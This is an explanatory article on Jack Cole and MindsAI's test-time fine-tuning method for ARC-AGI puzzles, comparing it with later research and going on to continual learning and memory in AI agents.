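# Jack Cole on test-time adaptation, continual learning and general intelligence

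## Jack Cole's background and his idea of what an intelligence test should measure

Jack Cole is a clinical psychologist and app developer who led MindsAI, a small team known for its work on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks that test whether a system can work out new rules from very little evidence. The AI researcher François Chollet began the series in 2019. Versions 1 and 2 use puzzles on coloured grids, and version 3 uses interactive games. MindsAI's contribution was to keep training a neural network during the test, on data made from each puzzle's examples. At the time, researchers were unsure whether neural networks could ever do well on such puzzles.

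Cole's method reflects his view that an intelligence test should reward learning something new on the spot. He has published little about this view alone, but he and Mohamed Osman, a machine-learning researcher and his teammate at MindsAI, explain it at length in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025). The positions in that paper belong to both men.

### From brain-training games to ARC

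Posting as jackcole on OpenAI's developer forum, Cole says he divides his work between private practice as a clinical psychologist and an app business. He is president of Mindware Consulting, Inc., which makes brain-training games, puzzle games and self-help apps, and he puts its downloads at more than 30 million. Its top app, *Mind Games*, is a collection of short exercises based in part on cognitive tasks, the small artificial tests psychologists use to study attention or memory. According to the product page in Microsoft's store, one exercise in the paid edition adapts the flanker task, in which a person responds to a target while ignoring distracting items on either side. Another gives practice in telling abstract words from concrete ones. The app keeps a history of each player's scores and uses some principles of standardized testing to convert them to a common scale, so players can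 see their strengths and weaknesses.

Skich lists May 2012 as the release date of *Mind Games*, so Cole was turning performance on small artificial tasks into comparable scores well before ARC existed. According to the app's description there, nobody has researched whether it has cognitive benefits. A rising graph shows that a player has got better at the games, but not whether anything more general has improved. Chollet makes much the same complaint about AI benchmarks. This comparison is an inference from Cole's career, as he does not draw it in his forum profiles or in the paper with Osman.

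In his OpenAI forum profile, Cole says he hopes to contribute to progress towards artificial general intelligence through evaluation, which he describes as "testing for intelligence", or through training algorithms or theory. On the forum of Numenta, a company that takes ideas for AI from neuroscience, he writes as Jack_Cole that he wants to understand both the human mind and artificial intelligence, and that each can inform us about the other. He thus links psychology and AI himself, but in neither profile does he specify which lessons he would apply from one field to the other.

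Cole and Osman won the 2023 ARCathon, an ARC contest run by the Swiss laboratory Lab42. In August 2024, ARC Prize congratulated Cole and MindsAI, which by then included Michael Hodel, on a third consecutive record (*Community Newsletter 6*, 2024). The team finished third in the 2025 competition (ARC Prize, 2025). Before the 2025 paper, outsiders could learn about the method from interviews and from an article that Cole and Osman wrote for Lab42's website in 2023. In *Solution Summary*, a rival competitor, ironbar, recalled that MindsAI had shared little information, but enough to reproduce its results through educated guesses.

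The safest description of Cole's current affiliation is Mindware Consulting and MindsAI. Whether he keeps any tie to Tufa Labs, an AI research company, is unclear. The first version of the 2025 paper lists both Cole and Osman under MindsAI and Tufa Labs, and a footnote calls MindsAI the core research team at Tufa Labs. A later version lists Cole under Mindware Consulting and MindsAI, and only Osman under Tufa Labs. In the summer of 2025 Cole was adviser and reviewer on the Tufa Labs entry that won a preview contest for version 3, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* page. He was not among the five people interviewed about Tufa Labs' version 3 work in the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), though an adviser could easily have been left out. His account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, is named "mindware" and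 holds ARC models he updated in November 2025. AppFollow's *Mind Games* page shows Mindware Consulting still publishing the app in July 2026.

### Skill and intelligence

Cole and Osman take their idea of testing from Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced ARC, Chollet distinguished skill, which is how well a system performs a given task, from intelligence, which he defined as skill-acquisition efficiency. This is how well the system gains new skills relative to its priors (what it had built in or already knew) and its experience (the practice it received).

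Chess shows why the two come apart. A program can play at world-champion level because its programmers wrote the relevant knowledge into it, or because it practised on millions of games. Both routes produce great skill, and both can leave a system that is helpless at draughts. With enough built-in knowledge or enough practice a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so the level alone reveals little about the system's capacity to learn. Chollet's remedy was to put the price into the measure. In simplified form:

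intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalization difficulty measures how far a task differs from what the system has encountered before. The full formula also weights each task by its value and each possible course of training by its likelihood. A learner that masters an unfamiliar game after fifty rounds scores far higher than one that needs fifty million, even if they end up playing equally well.

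ARC was Chollet's first concrete attempt to build a test on this definition. It became a larger public contest when Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize with more than $1 million in prizes (Sequoia Capital, *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*).

### One riddle, step by step

Cole and Osman call the grid tasks riddles. Each riddle has a few example pairs, usually between two and six, each made up of an input grid and its output grid. Each cell has one of ten colours, and the grids vary in height and width. Without being given the rule in words, the solver must find a function *f* that turns every example input into its output, and then apply *f* to a test input whose output is hidden.

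Cole and Osman open with an easy case that has three example pairs. The inputs contain a few isolated coloured cells. In the outputs, every red cell has gained four yellow cells at its corners, and every blue cell four orange cells along its sides. Cyan and magenta cells don't change.

A solver might first guess that every coloured cell acquires four neighbours, but the cyan and magenta cells do not. The next guess might be that only red and blue cells acquire them, always at the corners, but the blue cells do not fit that pattern. A rule with a separate clause for each colour fits all three pairs. Suppose the test input is a nine-by-nine grid with a red cell in row 3, column 3, a blue cell in row 7, column 6, and a magenta cell in row 2, column 8. The correct output has yellow cells at (2,2), (2,4), (4,2) and (4,4), and orange cells at (6,6), (8,6), (7,5) and (7,7). The magenta cell acquires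 no neighbours, and the other 70 cells remain background.

An ARC answer counts only if the whole grid matches exactly. Guessing is hopeless, since a nine-by-nine grid in ten colours can be filled in 10^81 ways, but a second attempt lets the solver try another interpretation of the examples. Requiring an exact match is also a weakness in ARC as a measure. Cole and Osman note that a model may identify the right transformation and still get a pixel or two wrong. It then scores the same as a model that got the rule completely wrong, so the score combines whether a model found the rule with how accurately it applied it.

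Version 1 has 400 training puzzles, 400 harder ones for public evaluation, and a private test set of 100 that are harder still. The organizers keep the private set secret and use it to score competition entries. The secrecy matters because a solver that had seen the answers could pass on memory alone.

### Testing what a system can learn

Cole and Osman argue that ordinary benchmarks "neglect benchmarking the efficiency of the learning process itself". Developers train a model on one part of a large dataset and test it on another part that closely resembles the first, so a high score measures a skill the model already has. Their example is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, on which models had begun to improve by learning the labellers' habits.

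Cole and Osman think machine learning's existing tests of learning from a few examples have the same fault. In Mini-ImageNet, a standard test of this kind, a system sees a few labelled pictures from new categories and must then sort more pictures into them. A well-known algorithm called MAML prepares a network to adapt to such tasks in a few training steps. Later researchers found that it succeeded mostly by reusing general-purpose visual features from its earlier training and learned little that was new during the test. Every task in the set is image classification, so features that describe objects well are useful for all of them. Systems that do no task-specific learning can even beat the ones designed to learn.

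They say the same habit backfires in ARC. A feature that helped with one puzzle can lead to a false assumption in the next, so the solver has to form new associations from each puzzle's example pairs. Suppose red objects flip horizontally and blue ones vertically. A system that summarizes each pair separately and then averages the summaries, as some few-example methods do, may mix up the two rules. The solver has to consider all the pairs together while keeping the rules separate.

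This is a good argument that ARC demands some learning, but a weaker one that an ARC score measures how efficiently a system learns. Cole and Osman themselves report that extensive training on ARC-style riddles before the test was indispensable to their best results. Such training, they write, gives the model Chollet's basic priors and subtler ones, such as a preference for simple transformations and a tendency to check each hypothesis against every example. All of that belongs in the denominator of Chollet's formula, but the competition score isn't divided by anything. The organizers limited computing during the test, to two hours on one graphics processor in the setting Cole and Osman used, but a team that had trained its model beforehand on a thousand times as many practice riddles as a rival would lose no points for it.

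The MindsAI team knew of the difficulty. In a 2024 interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Cole, Osman and Hodel debated whether their methods kept to the "spirit" of Chollet's measure. According to the episode description on the podcast site VoiceRank, they had some concerns but agreed that the approach was promising and adaptable to similar problems. That defends the method's usefulness but leaves open how much of the score comes from learning during the test and how much from preparation.

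### Why they call the riddles perceptual

Cole and Osman hold that ARC's grid puzzles, which have hidden rules, are more "perceptual" and qualitative than quantitative. Their first reason is that even a few basic priors combine into a nearly infinite number of possible transformations, and they know of no quantitative method that searches this space well. Their second reason concerns the problems on which deep learning already leads, including vision and language. They count both as perceptual because the significance of a part depends heavily on its context. If ARC is a problem of that kind, neural networks are the natural tool for it, so the claim is an important part of the paper's case for using them.

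In another of their riddles, several lines cross a grid, and the answer is the colour of the one line that does not intersect the others. A solver may notice that this line is also the thinnest in the first examples, then focus on thickness and overlook the crossings. More careful reasoning about thickness will not help, because the mistake lies in how the solver saw the grid, and it has to look again. Cole and Osman call this a problem of framing. Similarly, they say the grouping of cells into objects can differ from riddle to riddle, so a method that fixes its list of objects in advance will fail wherever the grouping is ambiguous.

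They also appeal to how people behave. A person who sees the rule usually just fills in the grid, and would find it slower and harder to write a program that does so for every possible input. Their own early trials went the same way, with direct answers outperforming generated code. Others seem to have been thinking along similar lines: ARC Prize's honourable mentions for 2025 included both Cole and Osman's paper and one by K. Hu and colleagues entitled *ARC-AGI is a Vision Problem!*

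Still, the label "perceptual" fits some riddles better than others. The red-and-blue riddle translates into a program of a few lines, with one clause per colour. A brute-force search through combinations of simple grid operations won the first ARC competition in 2020. Cole and Osman cite later experiments in which program-writing did better on precise, symbolic riddles, direct prediction did better on perceptual ones, and a combination of the two worked well. This evidence suggests that ARC contains both kinds of riddle, and that "perceptual" describes the ones that rule-based search handled badly.

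Cole's training as a clinical psychologist may well have shaped the paper's argument. He and Osman write of associative learning, framing, limited attention and depth of processing, and they cite Jean Piaget's 1952 book on the origins of intelligence in children when they contrast acting out a process with specifying it in full. But machine-learning researchers use several of these terms too, and the paper doesn't indicate which of the two men contributed which idea. In his own published comments on the connection, Cole makes only the general remark that minds and machines can shed light on each other.

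## How test-time fine-tuning works and why Cole and Osman train during the test

A new neural network has random weights (the numbers that determine its output) and can do nothing useful. During training, the network's answers are repeatedly compared with the correct ones, and an optimizer, an algorithm such as stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers usually stop the optimizer before they release the network, which leaves its weights frozen. The network can still adapt by in-context learning, which means using examples in its input.

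Cole and Osman object to freezing a network's weights after training. They argue that in deep learning, the network and the optimizer produce abstractions together, and that a trained network is only what the two produced for earlier problems. A riddle with an unfamiliar rule may require an abstraction the network lacks, so they keep the optimizer running during the test. They call this test-time fine-tuning (TTFT). They cite earlier work on the general idea, a 2020 paper by Yu Sun and colleagues on test-time training for image models, but claim to be the first to use it successfully on ARC.

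There is an obvious difficulty. An optimizer normally learns from a great many examples, and a riddle supplies only a handful.

### Making practice riddles out of one riddle

Cole and Osman use LongT5, a language model built for long inputs, in their experiments. They write each riddle as a single text, with a number for every cell, so that the network processes all the example pairs together. LongT5 has an encoder, in which the representation of each cell can depend on every other cell in the riddle. In a decoder-only model, the representation of a cell in an input grid cannot depend on the output grid that follows it. LongT5 did substantially better in their trials than decoder-only models of similar size. They suspect the main reason was the encoder's use of context from both directions, but they could not separate its effect from those of other design differences.

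The riddle in which red and blue cells gain coloured neighbours has three example pairs. TTFT begins by holding out one of them, say the second, as a mock test. The network gets the first and third pairs as examples and must produce the second pair's output. Because the riddle includes that output, the optimizer can train the network on a correct answer without needing the hidden test answer.

The program next creates variants of this smaller riddle by shuffling the colours throughout, rotating or reflecting all the grids in the same way, and reordering the examples. The optimizer briefly trains all of the network's weights on a sample of these variants. The network then attempts the real test input with its adjusted weights.

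The supply of variants is enormous. Any of the three pairs can be the mock test, a grid has eight orientations (four rotations, each with or without a reflection), ten colours can trade places in 10! ways, and the two remaining examples can come in either order:

3 × 8 × 10! × 2 = 174,182,400

This is a maximum, because a riddle with few colours or symmetrical grids yields many duplicates. There is also less to learn than the number suggests, as every variant derives from the same three pairs. Training needs only a small sample of the variants. Cole and Osman don't give the number of training steps, but *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) includes a recent recipe for the network of NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition. The recipe uses 128 steps, with one example in each.

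Holding out a pair can also remove information needed to work out the rule. If only the second pair contained a blue cell, the other two would not show what blue cells do, and a solver could not work out the answer to the mock test. Cole and Osman met this problem in the artificial riddles they generated for earlier training. When the examples left part of the rule open, the model tended to store a guess in its weights instead of inferring the rule from context. They therefore deliberately overspecified those riddles, but nobody can do that with a riddle from the private test set.

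Training every weight takes a lot of compute. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, needs less because it freezes the network and trains a small set of added weights. Cole and Osman chose full training for its simplicity and reliability, but said lighter methods might also work.

### Solving the riddle from several angles

LongT5 generates its answer one cell at a time, so an early mistake can cause errors in later cells. Cole and Osman reduce this risk with beam search, which keeps several partial answers and drops the least probable as it goes. They then add a second safeguard, AIRV (Augment, Inference, Reverse-augmentation and Vote).

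Suppose the solver makes eight copies of the riddle, one in each orientation, and predicts an output for each. It turns the eight predictions back to the original orientation and counts how often each grid appears. Four are grid A, two are grid B, one is grid C and one is grid D. The competition allows two attempts, so the solver submits A and B.

Cole and Osman think voting works because a task has many wrong answers but only one right one, so a decent model's correct answers match while its mistakes vary. This reasoning fits random errors better than misunderstandings. A solver that has settled on the wrong rule may apply it in all eight orientations, so that the wrong grid wins the vote by a wide margin.

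### Why a wrong first impression calls for retraining

The riddle about the line that crosses no other can cause this kind of misunderstanding. Turning the grid does not help a solver who has fixed on the thinnest line, because that line is still the thinnest afterward.

Cole and Osman see TTFT as a way to make the solver process the grids afresh, because its first pass may already have discarded information it needed about the crossings. Suppose the uncrossed line in the third pair is thick. When that pair becomes the mock test, the network wrongly picks the thinnest line, and the optimizer changes the weights. The network then processes every grid with the new weights, much as a person whose guess fails on one example goes back and looks at all of them again.

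The correction requires a pair that distinguishes the two rules. It is also hard to tell how often reframing raises the score, because Cole and Osman say TTFT also helps a network that already has the right rule apply it more accurately. A higher score could come from either benefit, and they report no experiment that separates them.

A later result suggests that the training does more than get the network used to the format. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), training a fresh LoRA on each riddle's examples raised accuracy on held-out ARC riddles. The gain vanished when the experimenters kept the structure of the examples but replaced the answers with wrong ones, so the network was evidently using the relation between inputs and outputs.

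### Results on the private test set

Cole and Osman tested their techniques on the private test set, with two hours on one P100 graphics processor. The set had 100 riddles, so each score is both a count and a percentage.

| LongT5 model | Neither technique | AIRV only | TTFT and AIRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, partly trained | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Base, fully trained | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large, partly trained | 10 | 18 | 26 |

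Cole and Osman describe the base model's gains as 260% from AIRV and a further 300% from TTFT. These figures are ratios of the scores, which rose from 5 to 13 with AIRV and then to 39 with TTFT, so the increases were 160% and 200%. The gains are still large, and a more optimized version with extended ARC training later scored 58%.

Cole and Osman never ran TTFT without AIRV, so their experiment doesn't show what TTFT achieves alone. The AIRV runs also used beam search, which they don't mention in describing the baseline, so beam search may account for some of the first gain, from the baseline to AIRV.

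Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison with a different model in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, using the 400 public evaluation riddles. Their network scored 29.1% with neither technique and 35.3% with reranking, a relative of AIRV that picks the answer the model finds most probable across transformed copies of the riddle. It scored 39.3% with test-time training alone and 43% with both. So training during the test helps even without voting, and in this system it helped more than reranking. But the two gains overlap, and neither comes close to tripling the score. The stronger starting point probably explains part of the difference, since a model that already solves 29% of riddles cannot improve sevenfold.

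The effect of model size is harder to isolate because Cole and Osman, lacking computing power, trained the small and large models on only about 10% of the data that the base model received. The large model still beat the base model without TTFT, but lost by 13 riddles with it. Cole and Osman infer that prior training on riddles matters especially for a network that will keep learning during the test.

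A rival explanation is that a large model completes fewer training steps in two hours. Cole and Osman answer that the small model, which trains faster, also gained proportionally less from TTFT than the base model. That is a reasonable reply, but the small model differs from the base model in both size and training. They did not include the natural control, a base model trained on 10% of the data.

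### What the network needs to know beforehand

Although the network learns during the test, it also needs a lot of preparation beforehand. Cole and Osman argue that an unprepared network would use much of its processing to discover, for instance, that grids come in pairs. Their training mix included computer code, which helped more than ordinary language tasks did. It also included riddles that a program generated by combining simple grid operations. They trained the network both to name the operations in these riddles and to draw the output, which worked better than training it on either task alone.

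Cole and Osman also suggest that long training moves the basic priors for ARC into the network's earliest layers, which leaves more room for the features that TTFT must create for a particular riddle. Earlier research had found that simple features emerge in a network before complex ones, and that long training moves some complex features into the earlier layers, a process called sedimentation. Cole and Osman's results are consistent with their hypothesis but don't test it, because they measured scores rather than layers.

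Later work supports the general point about preparation, with qualifications. In *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2026) used a LongT5 model of about 200 million parameters with LoRA training at test time. They raised its score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 from 12% to 27% in three steps, two of which changed the training before the test. They trained the model well past the point at which it had fitted its data, presented the grids in more than one reading order, and added a second training task, cleaning up noisy riddles.

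How much training a network needs before the test seems to depend on its design. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) compared two small networks that had never been trained on language, varying the amount of training before and during the test. TRM, which refines its answer over many loops, scored at best 19.6% on ARC-AGI-1 without prior training on riddles and 37.5% with it. VARC, which handles grids as images, improved only from 35.5% to 40%. Showing the networks more examples during the test helped in every comparison but took more than ten times as much computing. Each setting was run only once, so small differences mean little, but the gap between TRM's gain from prior training and VARC's is large.

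The extreme case is a network with no prior training. Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes CompressARC, which starts each riddle with random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on that riddle alone. It solved 20% of the public evaluation riddles. This is perhaps the purest version of the network-plus-optimizer argument, and it shows that the two can find some rules from almost nothing. But a standard image network called a U-Net, also trained only on the riddle's own example pairs, solved 0.75%, so an untrained network and an optimizer are evidently not enough in general. The network also needs useful assumptions, which CompressARC has in its design and Cole and Osman get from prior training.

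### Akyürek and colleagues take the method apart

The best-known study of the method outside MindsAI is *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, by Akyürek, Damani and colleagues at MIT (2024). It credits Cole and his teammates with earlier promising results, and Cole and Osman describe it as a replication based on their approach. Like Cole and Osman's method, it uses held-out pairs, transformed copies and a vote, but it trains a separate LoRA for each riddle.

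Akyürek and colleagues also put the procedure in mathematical form. Start with weights θ₀ and build a set of mock riddles from the riddle's own pairs. Then look for new weights θ that reduce

loss(θ) = sum over mock riddles of −log p(held-out output | other pairs, held-out input; θ)

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct output, so the loss falls as that probability rises. Their full version of the loss adds similar terms for the outputs of the other pairs, starting with the second. After the network predicts the real answer, they restore θ₀ before the next riddle.

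On a sample of 80 riddles, test-time training raised the number solved from 5 to 29. When ingredients were removed one at a time, the total fell by 16 without the transformed copies, by 11 when the mock riddles no longer included the other pairs as context, and by 7 when all the riddles shared one LoRA. The network thus did best when it practised inferring a rule from examples, as it must on the real riddle, and when its weights were specialized to a single riddle.

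They found that scores before test-time training were a poor guide to scores after it, and that adding riddles written by a language model to the earlier training made the final result worse. Models with one billion and three billion parameters had level scores after test-time training, although the larger had scored higher before it. The LongT5 results also hinted that size matters less once a network trains during the test.

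Akyürek and colleagues' own eight-billion-parameter model reached 47.1% on the full public evaluation set. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because they give the starting score as 39.3% in the text and 18.3% in their table. The text is probably mistaken, since the table lists 39.3% as the score of another group's system. The team could not enter the competition, because 100 riddles took them about 12 hours on a much faster processor than the rules allowed. Their scores therefore can't be compared directly with those on the private test set.

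### Direct answers or programs

Cole and Osman have the network generate the output grid directly because they found correct programs harder to generate. This gives up one advantage of programs, that a solver can check them by running them on the example pairs.

Li and colleagues challenged this preference, noting that their findings contradicted those of Cole's team. They trained one network to write programs, which they call induction, and another to answer directly, which they call transduction. The networks had the same architecture and training problems, yet each failed on most of the riddles the other solved. The pattern held when they retrained the networks from different random starting points, so it was not luck. Writing programs worked better for counting and combining several operations, while answering directly worked better for judgements such as whether a shape is more horizontal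 or vertical.

After scaling up, Li and colleagues reached 38% with programs and 43% with direct answers, including test-time training and reranking. Using a direct answer only when no program fitted the examples raised the score to 56.75%. This is strong evidence against relying on direct answers alone, but weaker evidence that MindsAI chose badly, because the full system sampled 20,000 programs per riddle, which took a lot of computing. When Li and colleagues cut this to a few hundred to fit the competition's limits and left out test-time training, programs solved 4% of the private test set and direct answers solved 18%.

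Test-time training also narrowed the gap between the two approaches. Li and colleagues' direct-answer network originally solved 42.2% of the riddles that their program-writer could solve. With the training procedure of Akyürek and colleagues, it solved 73.5% of them. Using both approaches still gave the best score, 61.9%, slightly above the human average of 60.2%. In its 2024 paper awards, ARC Prize gave first place to Li's group and second to Akyürek's.

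*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, credits test-time training with the top scores of both 2024 and 2025. MindsAI's own 2025 entry still centred on TTFT, along with augmentation ensembles and new pre-training methods. Programs remained useful alongside networks that train during the test. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined NVARC's winning system with a program search that uses no neural network, and found that the combination did better than either alone.

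Program-writing had improved greatly by December 2026. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reported 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 with agents that write transformation programs, test them and revise the results. The agents use a language model with 176 billion parameters, and Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices together. The objection that a correct program is harder to produce than a correct grid is much weaker for this model than it was for one the size of LongT5.

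## From adapting to one task to learning continually

A system can adapt to one task without getting better at the next. Adaptation means working out the task at hand, and retention means carrying something learned from that task into the next one. Continual learning means doing this over a long stream of tasks without losing old skills. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes continual learning as a key aspect of intelligence and one at which people excel. In the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), Lampinen notes a growing sense that it is among the areas where AI is furthest behind humans.

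### What MindsAI's system keeps

Cole and Osman don't say what happens to the updated weights after the network answers a riddle. They write that they fine-tune the model for each task and adapt it to the current riddle, which suggests that they start from the original weights each time but doesn't rule out keeping the changes for later riddles. The closest outside evidence is *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), which describes test-time training as making a different variant of the model for each task, and MindsAI as fine-tuning on each private riddle. Akyürek and colleagues, whose method closely resembles TTFT, explicitly restore the original weights. MindsAI probably discards its updates too, but this is an inference.

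Other competitors had a good reason to start afresh for each riddle. In *Iteration 3. Ideal test-time training setup* (2025), ironbar argued that ARC riddles are independent, so little knowledge should transfer between them and each should get its own fine-tuned model. The ARChitects, another team, also switched to separate training for each riddle in 2025. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) instead describes fine-tuning one model on the example pairs of all the test riddles and using it for every prediction. But that model trains on all the riddles before it answers any, so it doesn't learn from them in sequence either.

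Even if MindsAI did carry its weights forward, its published results would show only adaptation. To demonstrate retention, the team would have to show that solving earlier riddles made later ones easier. To demonstrate continual learning, it would also have to check that the network could still solve the early riddles. Cole and Osman report neither test. Some ARC researchers have worked on retention by other means. One example is M. Ho and colleagues' *ArcMemo*, on lifelong memory for language models, which ARC Prize named among its 2025 runners-up.

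### What Cole has said

Neither Cole and Osman's June 2025 paper nor Cole's undated profile as jackcole on OpenAI's forum discusses continual learning, so these texts don't show whether he thinks general intelligence requires it.

The paper is clearer on efficient adaptation, though the position is Cole and Osman's jointly. They present learning from new examples, rather than reusing old features, as a requirement for solving ARC, but do not call it a requirement for general intelligence.

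Osman stressed the network's flexibility in a March 2025 interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), but he was speaking for himself, not for Cole. The design of the Tufa Labs agent is also a poor guide to Cole's views, because Cole was an adviser and ARC Prize lists Dries Smit as its lead developer.

### Why networks forget

Keeping every update would be risky, because a neural network uses the same weights for many skills. Training it on a new task can wreck its performance on an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to produce it:

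output = *a* × *x* + *b* × *y*

Suppose the old task is to output 1 when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, and the network has learned it with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The new task is to output 3 when both inputs are 1. The network outputs 1, which is 2 too low. Both weights affect this output equally, so an ordinary optimizer raises each by 1. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the network gets the new task right, but it now outputs 2 instead of 1 on the old task.

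The network could have solved both tasks with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. The optimizer did not reach this solution because it was correcting only the error on the new task.

Developers usually avoid catastrophic forgetting by mixing old and new examples during training, as Cole and Osman do when they shuffle their training examples before the test. A system that learns from experience as it arrives can't do this. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it is just as inevitable in modern language models. People forget too, but more gradually and often in useful ways.

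Resetting the weights after each riddle keeps the network from permanently losing old skills, but it also erases whatever the network learned from that riddle.

### Sutton and Javed's case for learning without a stop

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), wants agents that never stop learning. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build them. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation that the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. More training beforehand cannot remove this need, because there will always be more to learn.

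Sutton points out that large language models got their concepts from training their weights, and he wants that training to continue after release. Cole and Osman similarly object to treating a trained network as finished, and they argue for keeping the optimizer running when a puzzle requires a new abstraction.

They differ over what the learning should look like. TTFT is a short burst of supervised training on practice puzzles with known answers. Sutton thinks animals don't learn this way, since nobody can show them how to move their muscles. He also calls synthetic data "a big mistake", and Javed adds that human experts must decide which synthetic data is any good. MindsAI's puzzle generators are a good example of this reliance on experts. But the objection is weaker for grid puzzles than for a robot or an assistant, because a puzzle designer can generate useful practice without simulating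 the physical world or other people's minds.

Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposes giving every weight its own step size, which controls how far the optimizer moves it, and having the network learn these step sizes. In the toy example, a tiny step size for *a* would have left it near 1 while *b* rose to about 2, and those values solve both tasks. He also proposes an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps adding units with new random weights from which the network can form new features.

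Javed says developers would have to train a new model this way from the start, because the algorithms learn how to learn while they learn everything else. Sutton hopes to make the combination work well within a couple of years, so the solution is still a research plan for large models.

### Learning with frozen weights

The ARC-AGI-3 games show how far a model can get without changing its weights. Players receive no instructions and must work out the rules by acting. They must also carry lessons from one level to the next. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* equates this with continual learning, but in the terms used above it is retention within a single game.

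OpenAI ran an experiment on these games in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly partly because of the official harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

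OpenAI changed both settings: it retained the reasoning, and instead of dropping old messages it used compaction, which summarizes a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as many tokens. The score compares the model's use of actions with a human baseline, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, but with the new settings it could use more of what it had already worked out.

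OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its model is better than the official score suggests. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a similar comparison for a later model on semi-private games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it had saved, and 99.9% with retained reasoning and compaction. The first run cost $26,000 and the second $19,000.

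ARC Prize had earlier observed that adding reasoning methods to a model tends to make it more accurate but much less efficient. Better memory improved both accuracy and efficiency, presumably because a model that remembers its conclusions doesn't have to reach them again.

An agent can also save what it learns in files. Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 agent in *No Silver Bullets*, published in December 2026, learns during a game only through its context (the text in the model's input) and saved files. In an example from Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, the agent writes its next moves to one file. A program checks the plan, carries it out and records the results in a log. The agent then uses the log, including the results of bad moves, to plan its next moves.

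Ryan Brown's Retrodict, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, adds a stricter check. A hypothesis about the rules must reproduce the game's recorded history before the agent uses any real moves on it. Like the mock tests in TTFT, this checks the system's current rule against known outcomes, but Retrodict then revises a hypothesis rather than the weights.

The gains from such methods can be large. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a memory, builds a model of each game in code and attaches a prediction to every batch of actions. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 85.1% on the public games, compared with the 13.3% that ARC Prize measured for the model in the official harness. The gain can't be attributed to memory alone, because the agent could also write and run code.

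### The case for changing the weights

All these agents rely on earlier weight training. Javed accepts that new context changes a model's state, but points out that the model learned how to respond to that state during training. A note therefore helps only if the model already has the skill to act on it.

His best example concerns people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of how the body is positioned. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Someone could write "watch your feet" on a card on the first day, but the card wouldn't replace the years of practice. If an AI system must also learn some things through practice, notes won't be enough.

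Memory in context also works less well over long runs. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) compares ways of managing context for agents that repeatedly try to improve a solution. In the first tenth of the run, compaction did about as well as the alternatives, with 36.3% of attempts setting a new best. Later, agents found improvements about 24% more often with "folding", which reduces each attempt to a short digest but lets the agent recover the full record. So a summary can lose details that matter later. But this result supports better memory as much as it supports weight updates, since folding doesn't change the weights either.

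Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, the founders of Engram, want to put knowledge into a model's weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, they describe training small add-on modules for each customer's team, so that a model knows a company as a long-serving employee would, rather than only reading its files when asked. The idea is plausible, but they are describing their own product and don't compare its results with those of a good file-based memory. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by a researcher who works on small ARC models, also expresses doubt that a harness will solve continual learning, but as an opinion.

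The evidence is firmer for adapting to a single riddle. Akyürek and colleagues' network already had the example pairs in its context, yet it solved far more riddles after training on them, so context alone was clearly not enough for it. The frontier models in the version 3 experiments are far more capable and may need weight updates much less.

None of this contradicts what Cole and Osman wrote about TTFT. They thought lighter methods might also work, including two that don't change the model's weights: chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in text before answering, and few-shot prompting, in which it gets examples in its input.

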